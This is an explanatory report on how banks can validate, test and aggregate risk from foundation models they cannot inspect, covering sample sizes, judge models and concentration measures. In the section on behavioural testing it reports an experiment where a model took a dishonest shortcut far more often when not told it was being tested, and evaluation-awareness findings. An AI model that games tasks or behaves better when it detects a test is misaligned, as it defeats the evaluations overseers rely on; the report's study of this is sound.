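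The bank could then count the customers whom both the credit and fraud applications misjudged when they ran on the same model, and compare that with the count when they ran on different models. Suppose each application misjudges 5% of 10,000 customers whichever model it runs on. If the errors were independent, the bank would expect 25 joint errors. If it finds 60 with different models and 100 with the same model, then 35 of the 75 extra joint errors come from customers who are hard for all the models, and 40 come from sharing a model. Because both counts use the same customers and tasks, the bank doesn't have to estimate difficulty from a statistical model. If the models differ in accuracy, it should also check how much of the gap between the counts comes from one weak model doing badly on both tasks.

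The main obstacle is establishing the right answers. Three tasks for 10,000 customers would require 30,000 judgments. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. The bank could save time by using known outcomes, such as confirmed fraud, but it will never learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. A smaller test might not settle the question, because with 2,000 customers the two counts would be about 12 and 20, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

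If the applications run on fine-tuned weights, the bank should repeat the test on those weights. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) suggests a similar comparison for insurers that share a foundation model, to see how much of their dependence remains after each fine-tunes the model on its own claims.

To find out which applications fail in the same month, the bank would need to run the same cases through successive versions of the shared model and count how many applications get worse at each change. One bank sees only a few version changes a year, so several banks would have to pool results to get a reliable estimate. Developers also retire old versions, so each bank would have to run the cases and save the results while a version is still available.

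## How can a bank validate a foundation model it cannot inspect?

A bank can test how each application built on a foundation model handles the bank's own cases, even though it can't check the model's design as it would for its own credit-scoring model. If an application gets through 300 representative tests without a failure, it probably fails less than 1% of the time. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, which few banks could run for every application. Even then, the bank learns little about how the application handles situations unlike the test cases.

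The developer usually keeps the model's weights, training data and design reasoning private. The bank can only send requests and receive answers, so its validators can't see which documents the model learned from or which kinds of answer the developer rewarded in training. The developer also may not tell the bank about every change to the model. An open-weight model removes some of these obstacles, but it seldom comes with its training data, and nobody can yet interpret billions of weights the way a validator reads the equation behind a credit score.

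### What US guidance says about vendor models

For decades, banks have bought models they can't inspect. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methodology, but they say the principles of model risk management still apply. They consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The bank should then monitor whether the model stays accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose, and document and evaluate any customization it makes. It can do this work itself or hire an outside party.

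None of this formally covers a foundation model, because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. The agencies still expect a bank to use its own risk practices to decide how to control such tools, and the vendor passage is a natural starting point. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will ask each bank for its own testing framework anyway.

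Conceptual soundness is the hardest of the four elements to assess. A validator can assess the reasons a borrower's missed payments should predict default, but no comparable theory explains why a model trained to predict words should detect a breach of loan terms. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve suggests interpretability measures and benchmarking as substitutes. Interpretability measures examine how a model arrives at its output, and most require the model's weights. Benchmarking compares the model with others, so it only requires access to a second model.

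A validator can review much of the application's design because the bank made many of the design choices itself. The developer may not explain how it trained the model, but the validator can still read the application's instructions, examine its search program, and ask why it uses the model for arithmetic instead of a calculator.

Developers describe their development data only in general terms, so a validator can't check whether it suits the bank's customers. Developers do often say when the data ends. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, that date is June 2026 for Anthropic's current top general-access model. A validator therefore knows to test every rule that has changed since then.

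Developers publish most about performance, but they measure it on their own tests or on public ones, and neither kind uses the bank's documents.

### What a validator can learn from a system card

Much of what a developer discloses appears in a system card, a long document about the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic published one with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The card also covers Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers subjects including a summary of the training, biological threats, hacking, harmful requests, the safety of agents, and hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

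| A validator's question | What the card offers |
|---|---|
| Can hidden instructions in a document mislead the model? | Tests in Anthropic's own scenarios, which don't include the bank's tools |
| Has anyone outside the company tested it? | Yes, including an outside report on its capabilities |
| Does it act differently when it recognizes a test? | How often signs of this appeared, but little on the effect |
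| What did it learn from? | A summary, which a validator can't compare with the bank's customers |
| How often will it misread our borrowers' accounts? | No answer, because Anthropic didn't have the accounts or the bank's instructions |
| Will credit memos get worse if we switch to this version? | No answer, for the same reason |

A bank can still learn about practical problems from a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, states that safeguards would keep blocking some harmless requests because the company had chosen a wider safety margin against hacking. A bank's cybersecurity team could reasonably expect refusals and test for them. The same card reports mixed results on harmful requests compared with the model's predecessor, so a newer version isn't better in every respect.

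The card is least useful for estimating how much money the bank could lose through ordinary mistakes. Its risk assessments mainly cover whether the model could cause severe harm to the public, such as by helping someone make weapons. A model could do well on all of them and still omit a loan covenant from a credit memo.

### What the EU AI Act requires developers to provide

In the European Union, a bank can have a legal right to more than the developer chooses to publish. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation has to let those companies understand what the model can and can't do. An annex sets the minimum contents:

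- the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, and the uses it allows
- the release date and the ways of obtaining the model
- the architecture and the number of parameters, or weights
- the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs
- the technical means a company needs to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training and test data, and how the developer selected it

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

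This would improve a validator's file on design and development data. But the annex doesn't require error rates for any task or advance notice to the bank of a new version. Developers can also protect their trade secrets, so what they disclose about the data's "type and origin" may be only a paragraph about websites and licensed text. A bank that buys finished software generally can't claim the documentation, because that right belongs to the vendor that built the model into a system. Developers of free open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk, so a bank can have an exempt model's weights but no right to its documentation.

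### How many tests are enough

The bank can't answer its main questions from documents, so most of the evidence has to come from tests. The validator first writes down what counts as a failure, such as a wrong figure or a missed breach of loan terms, and then draws a random sample of past cases like those the application will handle. The application processes them with its real instructions, documents and tools, and then staff who know the work grade the results.

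Suppose the application really fails in a share p of cases. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 tests and no failures, the bank can therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. It needs 3,000 to support 0.1%. If some tests fail, it needs more:

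| Failures found | Tests that support 1% | Tests that support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 1,050 | about 10,500 |

The bank has to set the number of test cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the bound no longer holds. It also needs new cases after it repairs a fault, because passing the old ones may only show that someone wrote an instruction to fit them.

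Requiring zero failures in 300 tests would also reject many good applications. An application with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. On the other hand, if all of a bank's 200 applications had a true failure rate of 1%, about ten would pass by chance.

A bank would need to grade 600,000 cases to support a claimed error rate of 0.1% for each of 200 applications. At five minutes per case, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 years of one person's work. A new version of the model could make the results out of date within months. Supporting a claimed error rate of 1% would take 60,000 cases, or about three years of work. An AI model could do some of the grading, but it may have the same faults as the model it grades.

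A bank can save most of that effort by requiring the stricter standard only where mistakes are expensive. If ten applications need 3,000 tests each and the other 190 need 300 each, the total falls to 87,000 tests. For an application that handles only 1,000 decisions a year, like the 300 low-rated applications in the earlier example, 3,000 tests would equal three years of decisions, so it would be cheaper to have someone check every real output.

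A random sample also contains few examples of any rare type of file. If 1% of loan files are poorly scanned documents in another language, a sample of 300 will contain about three. The validator should test and report on such files separately, because adding a hundred of them to the random sample would make the overall failure rate unrepresentative of loan files as a whole.

### When a bank can pool its tests

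A bank can reduce the 600,000 cases by combining results from applications that run on the same model, provided they also share the function under test. Suppose 40 applications use the same program, with the same instructions, to extract revenue from company accounts. The bank could test that program 3,000 times on a mix of accounts like the one the 40 applications receive, and all their owners could use the result. An owner whose accounts are unusual should still check some of them separately. Each owner would also have to test what the application does with the extracted figure.

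Pooling test results across applications is misleading when the applications do different things. Suppose a bank runs 15 tests on each of 200 applications and finds no failures. The 3,000 results support an average failure rate of at most 0.1% across the applications. But if one application fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the true average is only 0.05%, and the bad application has about one chance in five of passing its 15 tests. If it passes, an owner who relies on the 0.1% figure will underestimate its failure rate by a factor of 100. Passing 15 tests shows only that an application's failure rate is at most about 18%.

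Similar cases cause a related problem even within one application. A validator might write 30 questions about each of 100 companies' accounts and count 3,000 tests. If the model finds one company's layout confusing, though, it may get many of that company's questions wrong. Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent tests the sample is worth:

effective number of tests = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)c]

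Here m is the number of questions per company and c is the correlation between errors on the same company's accounts. With c = 0.2, the 3,000 questions give about as much information as 440 independent tests, so a result with no errors supports an upper bound on the error rate of roughly 0.7% instead of 0.1%. Running one question many times shows how much the answer varies but adds no new cases.

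### Testing without a correct answer

Validators can check a credit score against later defaults, but this works poorly for a credit memo written by a foundation model. A memo has no single correct wording, and the loan's outcome is weak evidence of the memo's accuracy, because a sound loan can go bad and a banker may have ignored the memo. Defaults also come too slowly. If 2% of borrowers default within two years, a bank with memos on 1,000 borrowers will see about 20 defaults in that time, and a model that changes twice a year will have changed four times.

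Validators can partly avoid the wait by testing the application on old cases whose outcomes the bank already knows. However, the model's training data may include those outcomes. A memo on a well-known company that collapsed in 2023 might seem perceptive only because the training data covered the collapse. Cases involving small private companies, or events after the training data ends, are safer tests.

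It is often better to divide the output into parts that have correct answers. For a credit memo, staff can check whether each figure matches the accounts, whether the memo lists every breach of the loan terms, and whether it identifies any missing information. They then need judgment only for the quality of the argument. Two people should grade some of the same memos without seeing each other's marks. If they disagree on 5% of those memos, the bank can't use the grades to show a failure rate below 1%.

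Other tests check whether an answer changes as it should when the input changes. A memo shouldn't become more favorable when a validator lowers only the company's revenue. Its substance shouldn't change if the validator replaces the owner's surname or reorders the documents. Validators can run thousands of these comparisons without knowing the correct memo for any of them. But consistency isn't evidence of accuracy, because a model that always reads a loss as a profit may still pass the surname test.

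Validators use stress tests to look for conditions under which the application fails. They might remove a page from a document, include two contradictory sets of accounts, or hide an instruction in a footnote. The results help the bank decide which documents to send to a person instead of the application. Because these cases are deliberately harder than normal ones, the share that fails isn't an estimate of the everyday failure rate.

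Comparing the shared model's answers with those of another developer's model helps staff decide which cases to review. Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and 42 of those cases are the same for both, which matches the joint error rate in one of the earlier examples. If the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of those 42 cases, the comparison will miss about 25 of the shared model's errors. The models will disagree on about 133 cases, and staff will find the other 75 errors by reviewing those. This makes it worthwhile to review that 13% of cases, but the bank shouldn't treat the remaining 87% as correct.

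### Fixed versions and contract rights

All these results apply to one version, so the bank should specify that version in every request, where the developer allows it, rather than default to the newest. According to TrustList, Anthropic will retire Fable 5.2 no sooner than 9 November 2027, so a bank that adopted it at launch would have at least a year before it had to move. The June 2026 export-control directive showed that a government can end access sooner.

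When the bank does move to a new version, it runs a saved set of cases through both the old and new versions, which programmers call regression testing. Comparing results case by case reveals much more than comparing two error rates. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 30. If each version had been tested on different cases, a gap of ten would often be due to chance. But suppose both ran on the same cases, and the new version fixed two old failures and introduced 12 new ones. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that bad less than once in 100 comparisons. The validator can also read the 12 new failures and look for what they have in common.

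When the model version changes, the bank may also have to change its instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for software developers, says that the model behaves differently from earlier ones in several ways, and it discusses instructions written for those models. A bank should therefore test the new version first with the old instructions and then with the revised ones. Otherwise, it won't know whether the model or the new wording caused any change in the results.

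The contract largely determines whether a bank has time for this validation. The bank would want several months' notice before the developer withdraws a version, and a period when the old and new versions are both available. It would also want prompt notice of faults and of changes that don't alter the version's name, such as Anthropic's decision to pass some Fable 5 requests to an older model. The bank should secure the right to show the developer's documents to its supervisor.

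Compensation from a vendor is a poor substitute for notice. The opinion article in American Banker puts the usual limit on a vendor's liability at 12 months of fees. A bank that pays $5 million a year for a model could recover at most $5 million, even if the model had contributed to mistakes across billions of dollars of decisions. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one that gets the model through a software vendor may have no contract with the developer.

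### Whether testing behavior is enough

Some people in the industry do not think this problem is new. Banks have long bought credit scores without knowing the formula and judged them by their results. The 3/n calculation supports this view because it does not depend on how a model works. It is equally valid for a credit score, a foundation model or a human clerk, as long as the test cases are a random sample of the cases that follow.

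The disagreement is about that last condition. A credit score has a fixed list of inputs, and a validator can chart how the score changes with each one. People can ask a foundation model almost anything, and a small change in wording can sometimes change the answer. Tests of a credit memo application may represent next month's memos quite well, but they don't show how the application would handle a document written by an attacker. For an assistant that employees use however they like, nobody can say what a representative sample would be.

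The condition also fails if a model recognizes a test and acts differently. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from the company's automated behavior tests of Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this appeared to influence a real choice. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, so a reader can't tell whether the tests made it look better or worse. A bank couldn't find out for itself, because the method requires access to the model's internals.

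In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and measured this effect in only one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, if a bank's validators labeled their requests as tests, they might measure something like the 7% when the application's real rate was closer to 34%.

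A bank can test the model on real cases, in exactly the form the application normally receives them, whereas the developer has to invent many of its scenarios. The bank can also run a new application alongside the existing process for a month, on live cases, without acting on the results. Nothing the model receives then distinguishes the trial from ordinary work. The bank loses this advantage when it tests rare and dangerous situations, such as an agent discovering that it can approve its own payment, because it has to stage them.

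Testing a model's behavior seems adequate for an application with a narrow task, a steady supply of similar cases and little power to act. For an agent that can move money, a bank would do better to assume its tests have missed something and limit what the agent can do.

### How far an outside reviewer can get

If a bank can't inspect a model, someone with better access might do it on the bank's behalf. The most instructive example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It studies whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which is far from a bank's usual concerns, but it also has to judge a system that another company controls.

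Anthropic's *Risk Report*, completed in August 2026, covers the dangers of the company's own models. It presents an eight-claim argument that misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Its listed limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness (a model recognizing that it is being tested) is more common than the company believes.

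METR reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

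Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on the company's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. Banks that read only the public version would have had too favorable an impression of that monitoring.

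METR has had wider access in other work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that outsiders should examine the safety evidence and report their conclusions, because it couldn't publish all of that evidence without helping attackers or competitors.

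The first results appeared on 5 November and concerned a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. With better access, METR could question a specific judgment, but readers can't fully check its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain how to interpret much of it.

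Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies. Developers don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors, by contrast, can compare a balance sheet with agreed accounting rules. A bank that receives a favorable review of a model should therefore ask which claim the reviewers tested and what result would have made them reject that claim.

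Reviews also go out of date quickly. The two reviews of the August report covered models that Anthropic had in July. When METR published the first review, Fable 5.1 had already been out for seven weeks, and Fable 5.2 came out four days after the second review. A bank using the latest version would have been reading about an earlier model.

A model's work on ordinary banking tasks should be easier to review than its risk of causing a catastrophe, because staff can agree on whether a figure in a credit memo is correct. Several banks could pay an outside party to test each new version on a shared set of 3,000 cases involving accounts, loan agreements and money-laundering alerts. At five minutes a case, grading would take 250 hours, or about 13 hours per bank if 20 banks split the work. Each bank would still have to test its own applications, but it could start from a list of the new version's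 known weaknesses.

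## What happens when the checker runs on the same model?

Grading enough test cases for 200 applications could take one person years, so some banks have an AI model do part of the work. If this judge model runs on the same foundation model as the application, it may accept the mistakes the application tends to make, and the usual way of testing a judge doesn't reveal this.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (2025) concluded that human evaluation alone doesn't scale, so judge models are often necessary, but they need careful design and calibration against human graders. Almost one-third of banks have partially automated their testing of generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, based on its study of 44 banks. Few use judge models to approve an application without human sign-off. These headline figures don't distinguish between judges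 that run on the same model as the application and those that don't.

### How a judge model works

In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement, drawing on their experience validating AI applications for financial institutions. The application writes an answer, and the bank's software sends it to the judge with a grading rubric. The judge scores qualities such as correctness and safety, often from 1 to 5, and the bank sets a threshold for each. A credit memo that scores 4 for correctness might go straight to the banker, while one that scores 3 goes to a reviewer. Staff also grade a sample themselves to check whether the judge's scores match theirs.

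A bank can use a judge to grade test cases before it launches an application, or to screen live answers as a checker. If the judge is lenient, it makes the application look more accurate in testing than it is, or lets mistakes in live answers through to staff and customers.

Testers often measure how good a checker is by planting errors in correct answers, so that they know where every error is, and counting how many it catches. But a planted error, such as changing revenue of $4.2 million to $9.2 million, might be one the foundation model would never make. If the model misreads figures in parentheses, the application will report a loss as a profit. A checker on the same model may read the accounts in the same way and pass the memo, even though it could easily spot the altered revenue figure.

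### A checker that seems to catch 80% of errors

Suppose an application errs on 5% of cases, and its checker catches 80% of planted errors. The bank would expect the checker to miss errors in 1% of cases. But if the checker shares the application's blind spots and catches only 40% of real errors, it misses errors in 3% of cases. The table shows both possibilities for 1,000 cases, assuming the checker raises no false alarms.

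| | Checker without shared blind spots | Checker with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught in testing | 80% | 80% |
| Real errors caught | 80% | 40% |
| Real errors made | 50 | 50 |
| Errors flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Errors that slip through | 10 | 30 |

The test score is the same in both columns, and the live figures make the worse checker look better. A manager who sees 20 flagged errors and believes the checker catches 80% would estimate that the application made 25 errors and the checker missed five. It actually missed 30.

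The 40% figure is invented. The closest real comparison is an audit of a system that answers questions about databases (Venkat and Anjali, 2026, *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the answers, and the smaller GPT-5 mini judged some aspects of them. When the researchers planted errors of the kinds the judge was supposed to catch, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers. But it withheld only 44% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had produced by itself, and it also withheld 36% of the correct ones, which is not much better than withholding answers at random.

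The two models' common origin may not have caused that gap. The system combined the judge's findings with other checks, and real errors may be harder for any checker to find. The gap can also be much smaller. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which covers AI-written clinical notes, the same judge scored 0.94 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.83 on errors physicians curated.

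### How much judges favor their own model

Other experiments isolate the effect of sharing a model by comparing how a judge scores answers from its own model, or similar ones, with how it scores answers from other models. Kim and colleagues, cited earlier, took the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and used its answers as the answer key. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. The overstatement tended to be largest for models from the judge's own developer. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

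With this method, a model that graded itself would score 100%, no matter how many questions it got wrong. A bank's checker should catch more errors, because it can consult the customer's accounts instead of relying on memory.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the problem extends beyond models from the same developer. They had nine judge models, all from 2024, mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's own, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of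 a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

A model can still favor its own output when the grading instructions are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judge models on requirements that a computer program can verify, such as a ban on commas. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it. In the bank example, a 50% increase would mean that a checker that misses 20% of other models' errors misses 30% of its own. The share of cases with an undetected error would rise from 1% to 1.5%, which is well below the 3% in the table.

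GPT-5, the most biased judge, was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures on coding tests as those of unrelated models. The ratio can be that high only because GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures. Several other judges showed no clear bias, and a few were stricter with their own output.

More recent models still show the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed the same answer. The figure ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges saw the answers without the names of the models that wrote them, and adding the names slightly reduced the bias. Removing the rubric made almost no difference.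 Physicians had not finished grading the answers, so the study can't show whether a judge ranked its own answer more accurately than the other judges did.

A bank that uses a pass mark should care more about the checker's scores than its rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than other judges did, which could lift many of them over the pass mark, though some of the difference may be general leniency towards all answers.

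Using a sibling of the application's model as the judge may not remove the bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open-weight models and did not let any judge grade its own answers. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than outside judges gave the same answers. Swapping the order of two answers also changed the winner in 55% of pairs, which is a more basic weakness. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for family preference in three model families and found none. The bias is common enough for a bank to check for it, but varies too much between judges for the bank to rely on another study's figure.

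### How much each remedy restores

The most obvious remedy is a judge from another developer. This removes the direct preference for the application's own model, which in the example based on Pombal and colleagues would bring the errors that slip through from 1.5% back to 1%. It does less about mistakes that leading models share. When judges had to choose the better of two answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the small models were right 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones. A bank that chose a small model for its independence would therefore have a much weaker checker.

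Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering calculations, found no sign that its judges favored models from their own families. Yet each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps for all but one of the models tested.

Adding judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and together they gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. On the main set of 1,000 cases, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges agreed on 319 cases and were wrong on about 29 of them, so a bank that trusted unanimous votes would have accepted those errors.

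Calibrating the checker on human-graded cases doesn't make it catch more errors, but it can reveal that the true catch rate is 40% rather than 80%. Staff have to grade some answers that the checker passed, because the flagged ones contain none of the errors it missed. In a sample of 300 passed answers from the earlier example, they would find about nine errors if the checker shares the application's blind spots and catches only 40%, or three if it catches 80%. With an 80% catch rate, only about one sample in 200 would contain nine or more errors. Grading the sample at five minutes per answer would take 25 hours for each application.

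The results of checking a judge against human grades apply only to the combination of application and judge that was tested. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends repeating the check whenever the developer updates the judge's model, and never letting a model judge itself. When the application and judge share a model, an update changes both, which makes a change in scores harder to interpret. If the average score rises from 3.8 to 4.1, the memos may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. The bank can separate these effects by having the updated judge regrade a saved set of old memos.

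Rule-based checks restore the most independence, because a program that compares each figure in a memo with the accounts doesn't use the foundation model. Venkat and Anjali tested their system on 240 answers with planted errors that its rules covered, such as a number that didn't appear in the data, and it withheld all of them. But rules can't catch errors that nobody anticipated, and few could detect that a memo omits an important risk.

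Rules and LLM judges catch more errors together than either does alone. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents that handle medical records. A rule-based checker caught 71%, a majority vote of six judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The combined figure would have been about 96% if their misses had been independent, so the rules and the judges showed little tendency to miss the same errors. If rules caught 71% of the errors that the shared checker misses in the bank example, the share of cases with an undetected error would fall from 3% to 0.9%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the 71% also comes from planted errors.

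The same experiment shows that a judge needs the evidence. Judges given only an agent's final answer flagged 56% of correct work and couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged. They did much better when also given the agent's actions and the medical records. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and made the judges worse at noticing misreported values. A bank should therefore give its checker the company's accounts, and be wary of including the application's explanation of how it read them.

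Finally, testers can plant errors copied from real incidents. Like human grading, this makes the checker's test score more accurate but doesn't help it catch more errors in live use. If the test set contained the application's own past mistakes in their usual proportions, the checker in the example would score about 40% instead of 80%. In practice the score would still be somewhat too high, because an incident file contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The bank also needs records of what the application received and wrote, and WatersTechnology reports that a third of banks keep no logs for their generative AI models. Those banks can't reconstruct old errors or have staff regrade past answers.

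### When risk and audit staff use the same model

Banks also divide staff into groups so that one can catch another's mistakes. Business staff make a decision, risk and compliance staff challenge it, and internal auditors later check whether both did their jobs. If all three groups ask the same general-purpose AI assistant to read a company's accounts, they may get the same wrong reading, even though they have different managers and write separate reports.

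Suppose each of the three groups catches 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, eight of every 1,000 errors will get past all three (20% × 20% × 20%). Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 errors come from a flaw in the shared model that none of the groups notices. Each group can still catch 80% overall if it misses only 100 of the other 900. If those other misses are independent, about 101 errors will get past all three, more than twelve times as many as before.

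This example assumes that staff accept the model's reading. An experienced auditor might reject it, but has less chance to do so if the model also chooses which documents to read or drafts the findings. AI agents can already do much of this work for model validators. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) proposes keeping a version of the validation process that uses no language model, as a fallback and as a baseline for measuring what the agents add.

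Buying auditors a model from a different developer would help only partly, for the reasons given above. As a cheaper precaution, risk and audit staff can take a random sample of cases, read the source documents, and record their own conclusions before consulting any model. If their conclusions differ from the model's more often than expected, the bank has found either a fault in the model or a gap in its staff's knowledge.

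## How can a bank measure and reduce its aggregate exposure?

A bank can measure its aggregate exposure by recording which applications run on each foundation model, adding up the work that depends on it, and estimating the damage if the model is wrong, changes or becomes unavailable. Reducing the exposure is harder, because moving half the applications to a second model limits the damage in the worst month but makes months with some damage more frequent and gives the bank more testing to do.

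### How banks have added up model risk

Banks had to aggregate model risk long before they used foundation models, and the simplest method is a scorecard. Staff score each model in the inventory, for example from 1 to 5, based on its materiality, its complexity and any weaknesses validators found. The bank adds up the scores and reports the total to its risk committee. The committee can use a rising total to spot a department with too many overdue validations.

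A summed scorecard doesn't measure the risk that applications will fail from a common cause. Suppose a bank has 200 applications on 200 separate models, and each scores 2, for a total of 400. If the bank moves them all to one model, each application still does the same job with the same controls, so the total stays at 400. It might even fall if validators think the new model is better than the old ones. The risk of applications failing together depends on the 19,900 pairs among them, but the scorecard rates each application separately.

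A dependency map shows relationships between pairs of models, with an arrow from each model to any other that uses its output. In the earlier example, it would show that the home-equity model relies on the first-mortgage model. It would miss the connection between a credit memo application and a customer service chatbot, which don't use each other's output, unless the bank also put the foundation model they share on the map.

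Other attempts express the total in dollars. Jacobs (2015), in *The quantification and aggregation of model risk*, noted that the industry had mostly focused on individual models, and discussed several ways to measure and aggregate risk across an institution. The consultancy Guidehouse describes a method that starts with a bank's past losses from model errors. If the bank has few records, it adds outside data and holds workshops where staff think of further losses. It then groups models by form and function. If many functions share one model, this grouping could hide the combined exposure, because credit memos and call summaries would fall into different groups.

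Any dollar estimate of aggregate exposure also depends on the assumed correlation between losses. Suppose the yearly loss from errors in each of 200 applications has a standard deviation of $1 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $14 million. If they always rise and fall together, it is $200 million. The correlation of 0.18 from the earlier example gives $86 million. A bank could study every application closely and still misjudge its aggregate exposure by a factor of ten because it guessed the correlation badly.

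### A register and a concentration index

A more useful method starts with a register built from the short inventory entries described earlier, which give each application's model and version. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, would also register shared instructions, tools and document collections, because a change to any of these can reach many applications at once. (Both work at the Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity.)

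The bank then adds up the exposure to each model. The value of the decisions shows how much money wrong answers could affect. An outage mainly delays work, so the bank also needs to know how many hours of staff work the applications do each day and how long that work can wait. If one application feeds another, the bank should count the final decision only once.

Suppose a bank uses 200 applications in $10 billion of decisions a year. Model A supports $7 billion of these through 140 applications, Model B supports $2 billion and Model C $1 billion. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, squares each share and adds the results:

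0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

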